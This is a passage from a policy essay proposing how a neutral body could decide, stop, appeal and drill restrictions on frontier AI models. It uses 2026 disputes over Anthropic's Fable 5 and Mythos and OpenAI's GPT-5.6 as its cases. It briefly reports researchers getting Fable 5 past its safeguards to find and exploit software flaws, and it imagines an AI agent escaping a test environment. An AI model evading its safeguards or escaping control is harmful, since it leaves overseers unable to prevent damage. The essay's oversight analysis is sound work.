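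The agreement should also state how sure the body must be that a model is dangerous before blocking it. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and *C* the harm from blocking a safe one. Blocking does less expected harm when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is above *C* / (*C* + *H*). If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the "more likely than not" standard of ordinary civil cases. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times worse, the threshold falls to about 1%. The civil standard is therefore far too demanding for a model that might help start a pandemic. *C* is higher for a model that hospitals already use, so withdrawing it should require stronger evidence than delaying its release would have.

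### Deadline, decision and reasons

A fixed 30-day deadline limits delay. The parties could file by day 7 and the body could finish its own tests by day 21, which leaves nine days for argument and a decision. Because a difficult test may need more time, the body could extend the deadline once, by up to ten days, if it publishes its reason.

The body could set any terms it likes or choose from a short list of decisions. A list is more predictable, and four options would cover most cases: allow, block, allow with conditions, or send the model back for a specified test. For each condition, the body should state who will check it and by when.

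Written reasons help the next developer predict the body's decisions, but they take time to write and may describe an attack. The body can write a full version for the parties and a shorter one for the public. In both, it should state what evidence would change the decision.

### Appeal, expiry and publication

A block should stay in force during an appeal, because a ruling for the partner would come too late once the developer has published the weights. Permission to release should take effect only after 48 hours, to give the partner time to ask for a delay. Repeating every test would take a reviewer another month. A review that checks only whether the body followed its rules and had evidence for its findings could be finished in ten days, though it would miss some technical mistakes.

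A block with no expiry date can remain after the reasons for it are gone, but one that lapses automatically rewards a developer for waiting. The Atlantic Council wants emergency orders to expire after thirty days unless the government renews them with new evidence. The government should also be able to renew an order by showing that the original problem remains. Otherwise, a developer that had fixed nothing would get its model back if no new evidence emerged.

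Announcing a dispute at once may attract attackers, but keeping it secret until the end makes it easier for someone to apply pressure unseen. Rosenbacke and colleagues sensibly suggest that the content of a decision record may be kept secret, but never its existence. The body would announce each case when it opens, publish its reasons when it decides, and close the case only after somebody had checked that the developer met the conditions.

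### The White House and Mythos

In 2026 the US government restricted frontier models three times without such a procedure. The first dispute was about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic announced it on 7 April and gave access to about 50 organisations. Later that month it proposed adding roughly 70 more, and the White House objected.

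Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, gives two reasons for the opposition. Officials were concerned about security, and some also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without hampering the government's use of the model. The security concern had some basis. Lowenkron and Anderson (2026) report in *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* that a few unauthorised users got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

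Anthropic declined to comment. thezvi writes in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that it was unclear whether the White House had any legal right to refuse, but that Anthropic complied anyway.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards.

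At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those it employed. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

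Just Security pointed out that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. The department relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to all foreign nationals. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

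The order's legal weakness was that users of a hosted model never receive the model itself. The department's own export rules treat cloud computing as a service outside their scope, and under those rules potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The department's best reply would be the risk that foreign laboratories could distill the model. On 23 June a legal technology company challenged the order in court.

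The dispute began when Amazon reported that its researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specifics about the concern and that officials had presented only verbal evidence. It argued that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. It also repeated Anthropic's view that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

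Officials disagreed about who had been unreasonable. One told Politico anonymously that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed there had been no interagency review and said the law didn't require one.

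The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The letter said that "appropriate safeguards" were in place (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*) but did not settle whether access counts as an export. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

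In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards and on releases of these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). Anthropic had also trained a new safety filter, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

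In the same account, Anthropic reports that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders also argued that the capability was not unusual. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government published no evidence against it.

### GPT-5.6, one customer at a time

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when the government asked it to start with a small group of partners. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* describes a memo in which Sam Altman told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Two White House offices had negotiated the limited release, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called Altman and warned him not to go ahead until more agencies had signed off.

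An unnamed source told Axios that officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards on a model with "Mythos-like" capabilities. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) describes a request from the government, and no legal order is known. But companies had just seen what happened to Fable 5, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary scheme.

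OpenAI accepted the limit as a short-term step in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026), but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Altman said he objected to the government "picking the customers", not to extensive safety testing. About 20 partners had access until 8 July, when the department cleared a wide release. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* that CAISI had done more testing and that OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions.

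In all three cases the government had interests of its own, so it was not a neutral third party. It wanted enough computing power for its own use of Mythos. It was in court with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in March after a quarrel over military uses of the company's models. The Commerce Department houses both the body that tests models and the bureau that restricted them, and it then negotiated the terms for ending the restrictions. The government's security concerns may still have been sincere.

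### The Fable 5 dispute under the procedure

| Step | Under the procedure | In June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | The government refers the dispute to a neutral body, and Amazon sends its evidence | The government acted on its own, after Amazon's report reached it |
| Freeze | Fable 5 stays available unless someone uses an emergency stop | Both models went offline the same evening |
| Evidence | Both sides file, and Anthropic can reproduce the result | By Anthropic's account, the government gave it only verbal evidence |
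| Burden of proof | The government shows a specific danger, then Anthropic defends its safeguards | The government announced no standard |
| Deadline | Thirty days | None |
| Decision | Conditions are possible from the start | A full stop, then partial access, then conditions |
| Reasons | Written, with a public version | A private letter without specifics |
| Appeal | An outside reviewer, within ten days | Only a lawsuit |
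| Expiry | An emergency stop lapses after 72 hours unless a second body extends it | No announced end date |
| Publication | When the case opens and when it closes | Largely through the press and Anthropic's own posts |

The parties carried out two of the steps, but late. CAISI tested the safeguards, and the government and Anthropic settled on conditions instead of a permanent ban.

Under the procedure, an official who thought the danger was urgent could still have stopped Fable 5 on the Friday evening. The stop would have lapsed at 5:21 p.m. on Monday 15 June unless a second body extended it. The main factual question was whether weaker models could also identify the flaws. Anthropic said on the Friday that it had already found some that could, so a neutral body with Amazon's prompts could probably have checked this over the weekend. If Anthropic was right, Fable 5 would have been back on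 Monday, perhaps on condition that Anthropic add the new filter by a set date. If it was wrong, the second body would have had good grounds for an extension.

The procedure would have needed a neutral body that the government trusted with sensitive information, and none existed. The Atlantic Council's more modest proposal would let the export control bureau restrict a model only after CAISI has made a written finding. That would have forced the government to state its evidence, though both bodies belong to the same department. The proposal would also give Congress's commerce and intelligence committees a written finding within 48 hours of any emergency order.

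### Stops that lapse

The thirty-day procedure is too slow for some dangers. An AI agent that has escaped from a test environment can do damage in minutes, before anyone could call a meeting. Such cases need automatic stops written in advance, like those stock exchanges use to halt trading when prices move beyond a set level. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require two people to approve any system that acts faster than people can respond before it runs, because they would treat the decision to run it as irreversible.

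For dangers that develop over hours or days, one duty officer could order a three-day emergency stop on limited evidence. A wrong decision does less harm if the stop is short. A three-day stop of Fable 5 would have lasted less than a sixth as long as the actual shutdown. The officer would have to give written reasons by the next morning, and only a second body could extend the stop, for perhaps fourteen days. Nobody could order another emergency stop on the same evidence, because otherwise an officer could keep a model offline indefinitely by repeating the stop.

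Automatic lapse also carries a risk, since a dangerous model could return because the second body failed to meet. Suppose two members must agree to an extension, and each is reachable on a given weekend 90% of the time. With three members on call, at least two are reachable 97.2% of the time. With five, the figure is 99.95%, so a few extra members remove most of that risk.

The ordinary procedure can be reasonably quick as well. GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to clearance in 12 days, and the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days. Both disputes were mainly about cyberattacks, and both companies assigned a lot of staff to them. A dispute about biological weapons, where tests may need a laboratory, could easily take longer than 30 days.

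### Time to build and time to check

Speed also matters before a dispute begins, because outsiders can't object to a model they haven't finished examining. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish two durations for every new generation of its models. "Time to build" runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. "Time to check" is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review defined in advance. They avoid the phrase "time to understand" because understanding may never be complete.

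The ratio of review time to training time would be a poor safety score. An adequate review can take as long as training or longer, and there is no sudden danger when the two times become equal. Length is also a poor measure of a review's quality, since a long review can miss the main problem and a short one may be excellent. A developer could also improve the ratio by making the review shallower.

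The ratio of building time to checking time leaves out how many reviews can run at once. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 90 days and each review takes 120 days, a ratio of 0.75. With one review team, each later review has to wait for the one before, so the first ends 120 days after its model is ready, the second 150, the third 180 and the fourth 210. With two teams taking alternate models, every review ends 120 days after its model is ready.

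Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog review debt, meaning consequential problems from one generation that nobody has properly assessed before the next goes ahead. Review debt is a better measure than the ratio, but someone still has to judge which open problems matter. The clocks are a useful warning that checking is short of people or time. The supervisor should run them, since a developer could start the building clock late or declare a review finished early.

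### Testing the stop before anyone needs it

A power to stop training or deployment may not work if nobody has tested it. The Fable 5 order was in effect an unplanned test. Anthropic could switch the model off within hours but couldn't switch it off for only some users, so an order about foreign nationals also cut off every American.

In a stop drill, the neutral body orders a stop without warning while independent observers time it. The drill ends when the last copy stops answering, including copies run by cloud providers and any AI agents still working in the background. The observers should also test partial stops, such as disabling one capability or cutting off one group of customers, and check that the developer can restore the service. Some drills should include customers. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that their internal tools and automated workflows might be making untracked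 calls to Fable 5. Stopping 1% of traffic for ten minutes would reveal many such problems with little disruption.

Drills are better at exposing a broken stop than at proving that one is reliable. If a stop works in all ten drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 30 successes in a row, the upper limit is about 10%.

The neutral body should practise its decisions too. An outside examiner could send it invented disputes with known right answers, some about dangerous models and some about safe ones, and count how often it gets each kind wrong. These counts would provide the first real measurements of the error rates that any voting rule depends on.

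A published list should show who can stop what, who can override them, and who must be told about the override. Such a list would have helped OpenAI in June, when a cabinet secretary asked for more signatures after two White House offices had negotiated the terms of a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that the list would also show people whom to pressure. Publishing the office and giving the holder's name only to the parties would lower that risk but make it harder for the public to hold anyone responsible.

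The number of stops is a poor measure of how well the arrangement works, because many stops may result from either careful supervision or careless work earlier in the process. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count how many decisions changed after a challenge. For instance, in a year with 40 major decisions, a developer might report 12 challenges, five changed decisions and one stop. The developer could inflate the number of changed decisions by making extreme proposals and then moderating them, so the supervisor should check a sample of the original proposals.

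The record should also include decisions not to act, with the date, the evidence and the reason. The Decoder reports that authorities raised no objection when Anthropic told them it planned to release Fable 5. Three days after the release, the government ordered the company to cut off access. A written record of why officials had not objected would have shown what had changed and whether the change justified the order.

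### Signs of failure

| Sign | What to look for | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers never bind | Models keep improving, but no run or release reaches a threshold | The developer made only minor updates |
| Exceptions grow | More exempt models or withheld records each quarter | The developer has more genuine secrets to protect |
| Work moves out of reach | More compute or staff at affiliates, abroad or in uncovered projects | Ordinary expansion |
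| Challenges come too late | Objections dated after the decision | Someone found new evidence |
| Reviews are always clean | Every review ends on time with nothing unexplained | The models were simple to check |
| Objections change nothing | A year of challenges without one altered decision | The developer prepares its cases well |

The American voluntary testing scheme showed some of these signs early. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that in August the White House told companies it would not test open-weight models, the only kind whose release nobody can reverse. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration had finished the scheme's rules by August but still had not published them in September. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether any threshold had ever applied.

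The GPT-5.6 restrictions slowed the release of models but not their training, according to a commentator quoted in thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*. If that continues, the gap between what a company uses internally and what outsiders have examined will widen.

A rising approval rate also deserves attention. For four centuries the Catholic Church appointed an official, the devil's advocate, to argue against every proposed saint. After the Church stripped the office of its power in 1983, John Paul II canonised more saints than his predecessors of the previous five centuries combined. That doesn't prove that any of them was undeserving, and a neutral body that approves every model may likewise have seen only safe ones. The invented disputes would help show whether the body is still doing its job, because they include dangerous models that it should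 reject.
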